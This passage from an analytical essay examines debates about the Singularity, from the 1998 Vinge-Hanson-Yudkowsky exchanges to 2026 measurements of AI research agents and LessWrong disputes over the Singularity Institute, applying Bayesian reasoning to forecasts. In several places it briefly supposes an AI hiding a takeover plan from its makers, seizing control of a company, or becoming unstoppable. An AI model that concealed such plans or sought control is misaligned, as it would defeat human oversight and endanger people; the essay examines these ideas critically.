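Damien Sullivan argued that companies are already a kind of superintelligence, since no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and concluded that the Singularity had happened or was under way. This is a defensible use of "Singularity", but the word then no longer describes a future event that people could prepare for.

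Peter McCluskey complained that the mathematical associations of the word "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine a sudden vertical jump, and he suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested something becomes infinite, which he had never meant.

Later writers narrowed the meaning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defined the Singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level, with each generation of intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. This definition keeps Good's mechanism and leaves out unpredictability, but it puts no number on "rapid", which is still needed to judge the claim.

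### The trouble with unpredictability

Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it was so overwhelming. He complained that many discussions ended when someone said that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end a discussion with "It is the Will of God". He also thought this version made people feel helpless, since they came to see the event as destiny.

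Bostrom called Unpredictability a "mental block" and pointed out that it claims not only that people know little about the world after the Singularity, but that nobody could know more. Anyone who believed the stronger claim would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did now.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. Above all, a superintelligence would probably have the values its makers gave it, so people could learn about the future by asking who would build it and what they wanted. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many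 park benches as possible, although he couldn't imagine why anyone would choose to build one. Someone who knew that goal could predict a good deal about the result.

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a lot about how minds work. Finney tested a similar analogy with insects. An insect does not "understand" anything, so he asked whether its built-in model of the world works on humans. It often does, as when a butterfly's habit of avoiding large animals protects it from people too. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without grasping their thoughts. He had replaced the vague question of whether an insect understands people with one that an observer could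 check, and the analogy then supported a much weaker conclusion.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but he reserved the description "very credible" for the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to know about. A few successful predictions would have refuted the stronger claim, but the milder one is far safer from refutation, partly because Vinge didn't say how much harder progress would be to know about.

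### How soon and how fast

Hanson accepted the milder wording and turned to what he now considered the central issue, which was timing. In *Singularity*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) argued that most thoughtful people would put few limits on what humanity's descendants might achieve in another billion years of improving their technology, and that superhuman machines could easily be part of that. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected such machines within a few decades, and expected them to transform the world within a few years of their arrival.

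Vinge argued that progress would be rapid by comparing human thought with natural selection. Hanson paraphrased this as a testable claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, whether brains or computers. He then raised two objections from history. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains had not become any faster. Computers had also become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hanson later built a model of economic growth on this kind of historical evidence.

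Vinge's story made two assumptions that More considered separately. The first was that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and the second was that everything would then change within weeks at most. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned both assumptions. He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not managed to make anyone much cleverer. A very fast machine would also have to wait for the results of its experiments. Separating the assumptions let people say exactly where they disagreed with Vinge.

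Finney defended the possibility of fast change, arguing that computers might have contributed little so far because there were too few of them. If computing power kept growing, it would exceed all the world's brainpower within a few decades, and later become thousands or millions of times greater. If machines also learned to solve problems as well as people, humanity's problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor.

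Hanson granted all this for the sake of argument and estimated what it would do to growth. Under Moore's law, the amount of computing power a dollar bought was doubling roughly every two years. If spending on computing also rose at 4 per cent a year, the rate of an ordinary healthy economy, total computing power would grow by about 47 per cent a year and double in slightly under two years. If output rose in step with computing power, it too would double about every two years.

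An economy that doubled every two years would be 32 times as large after a decade. At 4 per cent annual growth, it would be about one and a half times as large, and would take almost eighteen years to double. But Hanson was not sure that even a two-year doubling time was fast enough to fit Vinge's speculation about the world a month or two, or a day or two, after the Singularity. At that rate, the economy would grow by only about 6 per cent in two months and 0.2 per cent in two days.

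The estimate depends on Hanson's stated assumption that computing power would keep growing at its current rate even when it dominated the economy. If people kept spending the same share of a fast-growing income on computers, they would buy more of them each year and the doubling time would shrink. But output might not keep up with computing power. Finney himself suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true of economic growth.

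### Vinge's two sentences

Hanson had built the event around Vinge, hoping he would defend his views on timing. On 16 September, in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence seems a plausible eventual outcome if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that such intelligence, if it exists, will produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

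The two statements did not include the range of dates Vinge had given in 1993 or anything about speed. "Another few years" could pass without a superhuman machine, and he could still say that such a machine was plausible.

He did list possible outcomes. The Singularity might not happen, or it might come through a hard takeoff (a very fast passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence) or a soft takeoff (a gradual one). He thought a very hard takeoff, arising from large networks of small computing systems, was most likely. He ranked no Singularity second, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He ranked two outcomes joint third: using technology to enhance human intelligence, and "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are growing together into a single organism. He recalled someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought this last version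 had happened centuries ago.

A ranking without numbers does not show how likely each outcome is. If Vinge gave a hard takeoff a 30 per cent chance and every other outcome less, it would come first on his list even though he thought it would probably not happen. It would also come first if he gave it a 90 per cent chance. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare would want to know which probability he had in mind.

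Hanson (1998) gave up the same day, writing "O.K. Uncle" under the same title. He said he had been mistaken to try to focus the discussion on Vinge, because he had assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept and analysis to hold people's attention. It now seemed to him that Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come, but in Hanson's view he was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

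This was a little unfair, because Vinge had told the commentators what signs to look for. He asked them to imagine analysts in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never come. The analysts might cite what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in hardware power adds the same amount to what software can do, so even huge improvements in hardware yield modest gains. Vinge admitted that he had no way to measure software performance.

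But Vinge said what would make him bet on this outcome. If programmers kept designing large systems by conventional engineering, with every step determined in advance, progress would probably stall. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. The second sign appeared roughly on schedule. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built the leading AI systems by training artificial neural networks instead of writing rules for them. These signs are little help in predicting how fast a takeoff would be, which is what Hanson most wanted to know, but they were far more useful than Vinge's two sentences.

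### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was examining the wrong thing. On 11 September Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check for flaws. He thought a useful debate needed a specific model, with assumptions people could challenge about how computers would progress and how a self-improving AI would develop, and he was willing to supply one.

Hanson wanted to keep the discussion to Vinge's claims because discussions failed when everyone defended a different idea of the Singularity. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't defend his claims, Hanson would be content for people to agree that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. He also found Yudkowsky's model too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity was a real event that happens to a civilisation, and that Vinge had merely noticed it. He said he was asking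 about Earth's Singularity rather than Vinge's, which was the subject of Hanson's questions.

Hanson's rule stops people from escaping every objection by switching to another version of the idea, but it cannot show whether the event will happen. A critic in 1900 could have proved that one inventor's flying machine would never fly, but that would not have shown whether someone else's would.

A week later Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the claim itself. Hanson had called Yudkowsky the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning a sudden and very rapid rise in world economic growth. Yudkowsky objected that Moravec, Drexler and many others agreed with him. On 18 September, in another post titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked whether they all meant the same thing and why, if so many agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had passed editorial review.

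Yudkowsky said that he neither knew nor cared about economic growth. He expected something concrete, a superintelligence with a billion times the raw power of a human being. Hanson answered that it was not clear what "X times human power" meant, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He was right about the arithmetic. A person needs a few seconds to do one addition, while a desktop computer of 1998 could do hundreds of millions a second, which made it roughly a billion times faster.

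Hanson proposed measuring intelligence by the ability to solve real problems, and measuring that ability by the income a thinker could earn. He proposed using economic growth rates to say when the change would come. Yudkowsky could reject both measures, but then he had to suggest others.

Yudkowsky had also listed the assumptions he thought critics of the Singularity usually made. Hanson declined to discuss them, writing that there was no need to consider arguments against the claim until someone had clarified it and offered at least one argument for it.

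Yudkowsky then hypothesized that an intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps five times as great, would very quickly develop nanotechnology and reach billions of times human intelligence. He added that understanding the valid reasons for believing this required technical knowledge. Hanson replied that he had enough technical background to follow any reasons Yudkowsky might offer, and that a technical argument needed exact meanings for terms such as "rapidly" and "short time".

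The closest thing to a coherent argument that Hanson could find was on one of Yudkowsky's web pages. Researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers become as clever as the researchers and take over the job. They need two years for the next doubling, but then they think twice as fast, so the one after that takes only a year, and the next six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four, so the speed of the computers would become infinite within four years. Sullivan rightly asked of such reasoning why progress should be explosive, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and not merely exponential, with a constant doubling time.

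Hanson tested the argument against the past. If more thinking about computers shortened the doubling time in proportion, the doubling time should have fallen as the computer industry hired more engineers, and he did not think it had. No one would expect it to halve if the number of engineers doubled the following year, either. Engineers had also become more capable as their tools improved, but Hanson thought their design problems had become harder too. He had no figures on this and asked whether anyone else did.

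Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage to introduce positive feedback, not to describe a plausible future. He said he had defined "rapidly" and "short time" in other posts. He then gave his most precise forecast of the exchange. With computing power equal to a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years, and the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He wrote that he believed it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

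This forecast has numbers, but nobody could have used it to check whether he was right. It was conditional, so it could fail only if someone gave a teenager the resources of the Manhattan Project, and nobody was going to do that. Outsiders could judge it only by his confidence in himself. On the same day, he posted a parody of the Bible in which each expert, including the economist, sees the Singularity in terms of his own field, and all of them "are still debating".

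### What a measure can miss

Hanson had the stronger argument about clarity. As long as Yudkowsky did not say what "a billion times human power" meant, no observation could count against his claim. He could have proposed a measure other than economic growth without accepting Hanson's view of the world. For example, he could have said that within a year of a machine first matching a good engineer, machines would design in a week a chip that would take a hundred engineers ten years. Economists and AI researchers could both have understood that prediction.

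But income is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A pocket calculator does work that clerks were once paid to do, yet it earns almost nothing, because competition has driven its price close to the cost of making it. If many companies sold machines as clever as the best lawyers, each machine might earn a few pence an hour, and Hanson's measure would rank it below a human cleaner.

Important changes may not show up in growth rates, too. Sullivan imagined people dissolving into a single mass of linked minds while an economist noticed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". If a machine killed everyone, it would be the most important event in history, but it would not raise growth. Scientific discoveries may take decades to affect output. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased AI model. Even if results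 like these amounted to a sudden leap in mathematics and preoccupied mathematicians, economic statistics would hardly reflect it.

People who care about several kinds of change need several measures, and should choose them before seeing the results. Otherwise, enthusiasts and sceptics can each cite whichever measures support their view.

Hanson's refusal to consider counterarguments to an unclear claim is a sensible way to save time, because critics can't refute every possible reading. But an unclear claim can still contain an important truth, so the refusal gives no reason to think the claim false. A government deciding whether to prepare for superhuman machines would do better to write out the two or three most plausible readings and estimate how likely each is to be true.

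### OpenAI's success rates in 2026

AI researchers now have a measure much like the one Hanson asked Yudkowsky to supply, and they can use it without first settling what intelligence is. They describe a task by how long a skilled person would need for it and record how often an AI system completes tasks of that length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls the length at which a system succeeds half the time its "time horizon". A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

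OpenAI applied the idea to its own staff's work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). Its researchers delegate tasks to agents, AI systems that can carry out long series of steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in March agents working without human help completed 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

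These figures settle some questions that people in 1998 could only speculate about. AI systems do research work at a leading laboratory, including many jobs that would take a person most of a day. They also fail at, or need help with, more than half the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So these systems are useful for research, but they could not take over every half-day job from the laboratory's staff.

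It is less clear how much the agents themselves improved. Suppose half of a laboratory's requests are for monitoring, where agents succeed 79 per cent of the time, and half are for the code that runs models, where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 52 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make three quarters of their requests for monitoring, the rate rises to about 66 per cent with the same agents. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents and better choices of task may both have contributed.

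The meaning of "success" also matters. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI (2026) said that it had used an AI system to classify the outcomes and had excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also announced in that report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is much clearer than "X times human power", but "can" is still vague, because it could describe a system that completes one such task in ten or one that completes nine in ten.

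The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal data with an extrapolation from METR's tests. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolation gave the best systems a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data, which works out to about twelve minutes. When he compared the same models, the extrapolated horizon was still 33 times as long.

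Naam concludes that the influential charts are wrong and that AI is much less capable in actual use than they suggest. But test designers choose tasks with clear instructions and results a computer can check, while real requests are often messy, and some may be impossible for anyone. The charts' figure and the figure for actual use could both be accurate for the tasks behind them. A time horizon means little unless the speaker says which tasks it covers and how often the system must succeed.

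AI's research capabilities will probably not get easier to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. They had added tasks that require more judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and success on well-defined tasks may be little evidence that AI systems can do it well.

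None of these success rates measures the speed of progress, which was Hanson's original question. If agents did half of a research project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly predicted in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, what used to be a year's progress takes a little over six months. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but it had not run a controlled experiment.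 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

A speed-up of this size would be very important, but it would not yet be the explosion that Yudkowsky predicted. A laboratory that adopts a better tool may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up again. In an explosion, each gain would bring the next one sooner. To show this, METR would have to repeat the measurement several times and find the rate still climbing.

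## The burden of proof and how much evidence is enough

Even when a claim is clear, people have to decide who should supply evidence and how much is enough. In 1998 Hanson would not discuss objections to explosive growth until someone had argued for it, while Yudkowsky wanted to examine the sceptics' assumptions. The same disagreement arose on LessWrong in 2010. By then it affected where people donated, because the Singularity Institute was asking for money.

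### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The best-known rule about startling claims is that they require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this wording famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. If a traveller says that a dead man came back to life, the listener should ask whether it is more likely that the man did or that the traveller is lying or mistaken.

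Bayes' theorem turns Hume's comparison into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, which is a 1 per cent chance, and the evidence is twenty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, or about 17 per cent. The claim is now about 17 times as probable as before, but it is still probably false. A likelihood ratio of 99 would bring it to an even chance, and a ratio of 891 would bring it to 90 per cent.

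Several pieces of moderate evidence can together be as strong as one very strong piece. A second piece with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. Ten newspapers that copy the same press release provide little more evidence than one.

Extraordinary evidence is often easy to get. Britain has tens of millions of cars, so the chance that a stranger's car has any particular registration number is tiny. But if she tells you the number, you should believe her, because someone with a different number would almost never give that one. Her word would be much weaker evidence if she could win a prize for having that number.

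In 2007 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about when Sagan's rule applies. Yudkowsky thought it applied to claims with a very low prior probability, and Hanson thought it applied when people can too easily claim more than their evidence justifies. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, Hanson imagined someone who warns of a coming disaster. This person has real but imperfect information about its size and benefits from being accurate, but also gets more attention for predicting a bigger disaster. Listeners should scale the warning down to remove the exaggeration, and then scale it down further because big disasters are rarer than small ones, so a mistaken estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

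If these two corrections together come to a factor of thirty, listeners should expect about a million deaths when warned of 30 million, and about a thousand when warned of 30,000. In Hanson's model, the discount is the same proportion however unlikely the claim is. He believed the desire for attention mattered more in practice than honest error, but admitted he had not shown this.

The model gives listeners a good reason to ask what a speaker gains by exaggerating. A charity that raises money by warning of human extinction clearly gains something. But the model doesn't determine how big the discount should be in a real case, so someone who already dislikes the charity can choose a factor of three thousand.

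### Improbable claims and important ones

People call a claim extraordinary when it is improbable or when a great deal depends on it. Only its improbability enters Bayes' rule, through the prior odds.

The Alignment Forum article *extraordinary claims* uses the example of a house in San Francisco. Many people own one, so a claim to own one is not improbable. A buyer might still pay a third party to check the title. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the seller of a million-dollar house doesn't own it, the buyer stands to lose $20,000 on average, so a check that costs a few hundred dollars is well worth it. The high price justifies the check without making the seller any less likely to be honest.

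Yudkowsky defended the Singularity Institute in 2012 by warning against confusing large consequences with a low prior probability. A LessWrong commenter called TheOtherDave had written that calling an organisation exceptionally good at using money to reduce the risk of human extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Global warming has enormous consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat, so it would take extraordinary evidence to show that it does not. Yudkowsky suggested asking which well-supported belief would have to be false if the claim were true. In his view, even an AI that appeared as early as 2025, improved itself and ended the world would not contradict any well-supported scientific belief.

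TheOtherDave replied that he had meant improbability. He argued that most organisations are not exceptionally good at reducing the risk of extinction, so the Institute probably wasn't either unless it could show otherwise. This is a good answer, since at most one organisation can be the best at anything, however dangerous AI may be.

Yudkowsky's test is useful for recognising miracles, but it is too lenient for most other claims. If a friend opens a restaurant and predicts that it will be the most profitable in the country within a year, the prediction could come true without violating any law of science. It is still very improbable, because there are thousands of restaurants and only one can be the most profitable.

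Another commenter gave a better reason to be cautious about the Institute: nobody could check its results. A heavy sixty-year-old man might have a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. If a clinic treats a large group of such men and only 5 per cent have heart attacks, the treatment is probably working. But suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 1 per cent, and a team of mathematicians reduces it to 0.8 per cent. The decade will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe whether the team succeeds or not. Donors would therefore learn almost nothing from the outcome, and the team would have little chance to learn from its mistakes.

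High stakes can even justify acting on weaker evidence if little would be lost by acting, as with the chemical in baby bottles. Another LessWrong commenter argued that high stakes call for stronger evidence, because people are very bad at judging arguments they cannot test. He gave the example of the Maya, who he said had killed people so that the sun would rise. Whether high stakes call for more or less evidence therefore depends on how much would be lost by acting on a false claim. A small grant for research into AI risk wastes little if the claim is false, but giving away one's savings would require much better evidence.

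### The 2010 dispute over the Institute's claims

In 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German who wrote on LessWrong under the name XiXiDu, asked there whether he should believe what the Singularity Institute claimed. He said he did not have the education to judge several claims that he took to be part of its case:

- People will build a superhuman AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control.
- Advanced molecular nanotechnology is possible, and such an AI could use it to do great harm.
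- Progress will be exponential and will not take many centuries.
- It is worth spending most of one's resources on a future whose likelihood one cannot judge.
- Yudkowsky and the Institute are the right people, and the only ones, to lead the work.

Some readers objected that the Institute had never claimed some of these things. But Kruel's main complaint was that the claims formed a complicated framework of estimates that supported one another. He wrote that "in German I'd call that a castle in the air". He compared the reasoning to debt, because people were drawing conclusions from an assumption they still owed evidence for. He also asked why better-known thinkers were not equally alarmed.

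Estimates that support one another can all be wrong. Someone might argue that a superhuman AI would be dangerous because it could invent advanced nanotechnology, and that such nanotechnology is feasible because a superhuman AI could invent it. These estimates seem to support each other, but nobody has yet given independent evidence for either. Kruel described a story of this kind, in which an AI solves the problems of nanotechnology, sends the solutions to a researcher and later gains control of the researcher's company.

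Another critic turned Kruel's complaint into a list of shorter questions, including what evidence the Institute had presented that the Singularity was near. Yudkowsky denied that the Institute had said it was near and asked, "What kind of evidence would you want aside from a demonstrated Singularity?" He thought it was legitimate to extrapolate from well-supported generalisations to things nobody had yet observed. Someone asked in reply what he expected to see if explosive self-improvement was possible, and what data would surprise him.

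Yudkowsky was right that nobody could reasonably demand to see a superhuman machine before believing that one was possible. But weaker evidence could exist, and by 2026 it did. OpenAI's agents were doing useful research work. One would expect this on the way to an intelligence explosion, but also if AI became a very useful research tool and progress then levelled off, so the likelihood ratio between those two futures is modest. The same result would have been very surprising to someone who thought machines could never do research.

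A commenter called gwern asked Kruel what he would accept as evidence and offered three examples:

- Programs in a contest run by the film company Netflix had found connections in viewing data that made no sense to people.
- A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, had produced a circuit that worked although some of its necessary parts were not connected to anything.
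- The chess program Rybka had a rating of 3265, compared with 2851 for Kasparov at his peak and about 2500 for a new grandmaster.

Rybka's 414-point rating lead over Kasparov means that it would score about 92 per cent against him under the standard rating formula. That was strong evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, at least in chess.

Kruel said that gwern had come much closer than anyone else to giving him evidence. But he thought chess was too unlike the abilities a machine would need to overpower humanity. He noted that the winning program in the Netflix contest had improved on the company's own by only about 10 per cent. He also doubted that any of this showed machines could keep improving themselves.

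A commenter called soreff gave a reason to doubt that a far cleverer machine would do much better than a person. The problems an AI must solve may be like breaking athletic records when results vary at random and the athletes themselves do not improve. On average there are about five records in the first hundred attempts and ten in the first ten thousand, so a hundredfold increase in effort only doubles the number. Soreff also pointed out that a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, can make itself faster by compiling itself, but the gains soon run out. Gwern objected that a compiler has to preserve what a program does, which limits how much it can improve. An AI that redesigned itself would have much more freedom, but nobody knew whether it would find large improvements or only small ones.

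Much of the anger in the thread was about background reading. Yudkowsky told Kruel to read his debate with Hanson about fast takeoff and the Sequences, his very long series of posts on reasoning, which includes many on quantum physics. He was busy with the Singularity Summit and asked other people to look up the links. One reader said Kruel was refusing to read the Sequences and demanding that someone justify everything in a few paragraphs. Kruel replied that hiding the Institute's estimates beneath thousands of posts and comments was not transparent. Another user thought an organisation asking for money should be able to explain itself in both long and short versions, even if it had to repeat itself often.

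Yudkowsky had also taken Kruel for someone looking for an excuse to do nothing. He apologised when he learned that Kruel was a donor.

A group can reasonably ask critics to read its argument before rejecting it, but if every unusual group could demand a hundred hours of reading, nobody would have time to judge more than a few. With a two-page outline that gave a probability for each step, Kruel could have identified the steps he doubted and read the posts about those. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, conceded in 2012 that its arguments were often vague and said it was working on clearer ones.

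### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of proof, because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. There is no such rule for estimating probabilities. Someone who predicts that an intelligence explosion will not happen needs reasons as much as someone who predicts that it will, and if neither has any, they should both be unsure. A charity that wants money does have to make its case, since a donor can give the money to someone else without refuting the charity's claims.

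Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) is a conversation between the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tallinn thought it obvious that intelligence is "highly explosive", because human intelligence had disrupted the planet so much in the last hundred thousand years. He concluded that "the burden of proof shifts" to those who say that the Institute's work cannot be useful.

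Human history shows that intelligence can be enormously powerful. It is much weaker evidence about speed, since people spent nearly nine tenths of those hundred thousand years as hunters and gatherers, and it is no evidence that one particular institute can make AI safer. Tallinn also asked too much of his opponents, because a donor can think another charity is a better bet without believing that the Institute's work "cannot" be useful.

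Yudkowsky also tried to shift the burden by arguing that many of his claims were "antipredictions", meaning that they sounded specific but only denied something more specific. Someone who says that a particular lottery ticket will lose is making an antiprediction, and doesn't need to know how the draw works. Similarly, he said, most possible artificial minds would not happen to think at human speed, and most would not happen to want what people want. On this view, the person who expects a friendly machine that thinks at human speed is making the unlikely claim.

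The argument about speed is fairly convincing, since electronic circuits work far faster than neurons. But the argument about goals depends on how designers will choose among possible minds. Most possible arrangements of steel and rubber are not cars, yet car factories produce cars nearly every time, because engineers aim for them and test the results. Yudkowsky therefore could not show that an AI's goals would probably be harmful just by counting possible minds. He needed evidence that designers would miss what they were aiming for, and he had arguments for this.

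### The absurdity heuristic

Some people rejected the Singularity because it sounded ridiculous, without looking at any evidence. Yudkowsky called this the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that the stranger an idea sounds, the less likely it is to be true. He argued that the future is often absurd by the standards of the past. In 2007 he asked readers to imagine how people in 1901 would have reacted to the claim that there is an absolute speed limit, or that billions of powerful adding machines would one day form a worldwide network. Both turned out to be true, but people in 1901 would have found them about as believable as the nonsense he made up for comparison.

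In his view, an idea feels absurd when it is unfamiliar, and that feeling is a poor guide to what new technology can do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, likewise thought that most of the scorn for the Singularity was superficial, since the idea sounded like science fiction and was easy to laugh at.

Yudkowsky's examples show that absurd ideas can be true, but not how often they are. The worldwide computer network was built, but most of the many forecasts of things like household robots by 1980 failed. If one in a hundred strange predictions comes true, compared with thirty in a hundred ordinary ones, then strangeness is useful evidence against a prediction for someone who knows nothing else about it. It becomes much less useful once that person has examined the reasons for the prediction. A busy reader can sensibly use the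 absurdity heuristic to decide which arguments to read first, but not to refute an argument they have already read.

### Chains of conjectures

If a conclusion needs several things to be true at once, it can be much less likely than any of them. If five independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A listener who finds each step convincing may therefore be persuaded of a conclusion that is probably false.

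Kruel set out a chain of this kind in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. He argued that an intelligence explosion requires all five of these premises:

1. Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default result of creating a general artificial intelligence.
5. People will develop such an intelligence quickly.

Kruel used antimatter to show how something can be possible but not feasible. Half a gram would make a bomb as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but producing that much would take two billion years. He also imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and strategists back in time with machine guns to conquer the Roman Empire. They would soon run out of ammunition and could not make more without modern industry. Kruel thought a very clever AI would likewise depend on a whole civilisation for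 its resources.

Multiplying the probabilities of Kruel's five premises is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Anything economically feasible must also be physically and logically possible, so someone who gives the third premise an 80 per cent chance has already allowed for the first two. If the last two premises then have an 80 per cent chance each, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Multiplying all five numbers would count the same doubts several times.

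Some of Kruel's doubts have also aged badly. He thought an AI could not hide a plan to take over the world, because its makers could inspect its algorithms. But researchers can only partly work out how the trained neural networks of 2026 produce their results.

Nielsen used a shorter chain of three steps. He asked how likely it is that people will build computers at least as intelligent as humans within a hundred years, that those computers will then rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and that this will transform the world beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps anything from 10 to 90 per cent and the last anything from 20 to 90 per cent. Multiplying the lowest numbers gives 0.2 per cent, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70 per cent. For people with more moderate views, the range was roughly 1 to 50 per cent.

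A commenter objected that Nielsen could make the total probability as low as he liked by adding steps. Nielsen answered that splitting a step changes nothing if the probabilities are consistent. For example, a step with a 64 per cent chance can be split into two steps with an 80 per cent chance each, which still multiply to 64 per cent. Nielsen's mathematics was right, but the commenter's objection holds in practice because people don't always assign probabilities consistently. Someone who gives every uncertain step 80 per cent, however small the step, will get 33 per cent from a chain of five and 11 per cent from a chain of ten, even if both chains describe the same event. One remedy is to estimate the conclusion directly as well, and to look for the mistake if the two answers are far apart.

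A chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same result. Vinge, for example, named four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each has an independent 33 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 per cent. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon made this kind of argument in a passage that Kruel quotes in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* They said that an intelligence explosion, like the evolution of eyes, can come about through many paths, and that people tend to underestimate the likelihood of such events.

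Kruel replied that having many routes to an outcome does not make it likely if they all share an unlikely step. In his example, Mary's trip to the supermarket seems likely because she might go for food, a drink or a coffee machine. But whatever her reason, she needs money, the shop has to be open, and Mary has to be a person rather than, say, a dog. Similarly, if every route to an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can quickly improve itself, and the chance of that is only 10 per cent, then even a thousand routes cannot raise the total probability above 10 per cent.

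Karnofsky, whom Kruel also quotes, observed that anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it seems to depend on indefinitely many conditions. His critique of the Institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out the Institute's case as a series of claims, including that an AI would probably try to maximise some goal and that people would be unable to stop it. A fair estimate needs to list both the conditions shared by every route to the predicted outcome and the different routes that remain once those conditions hold.

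### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

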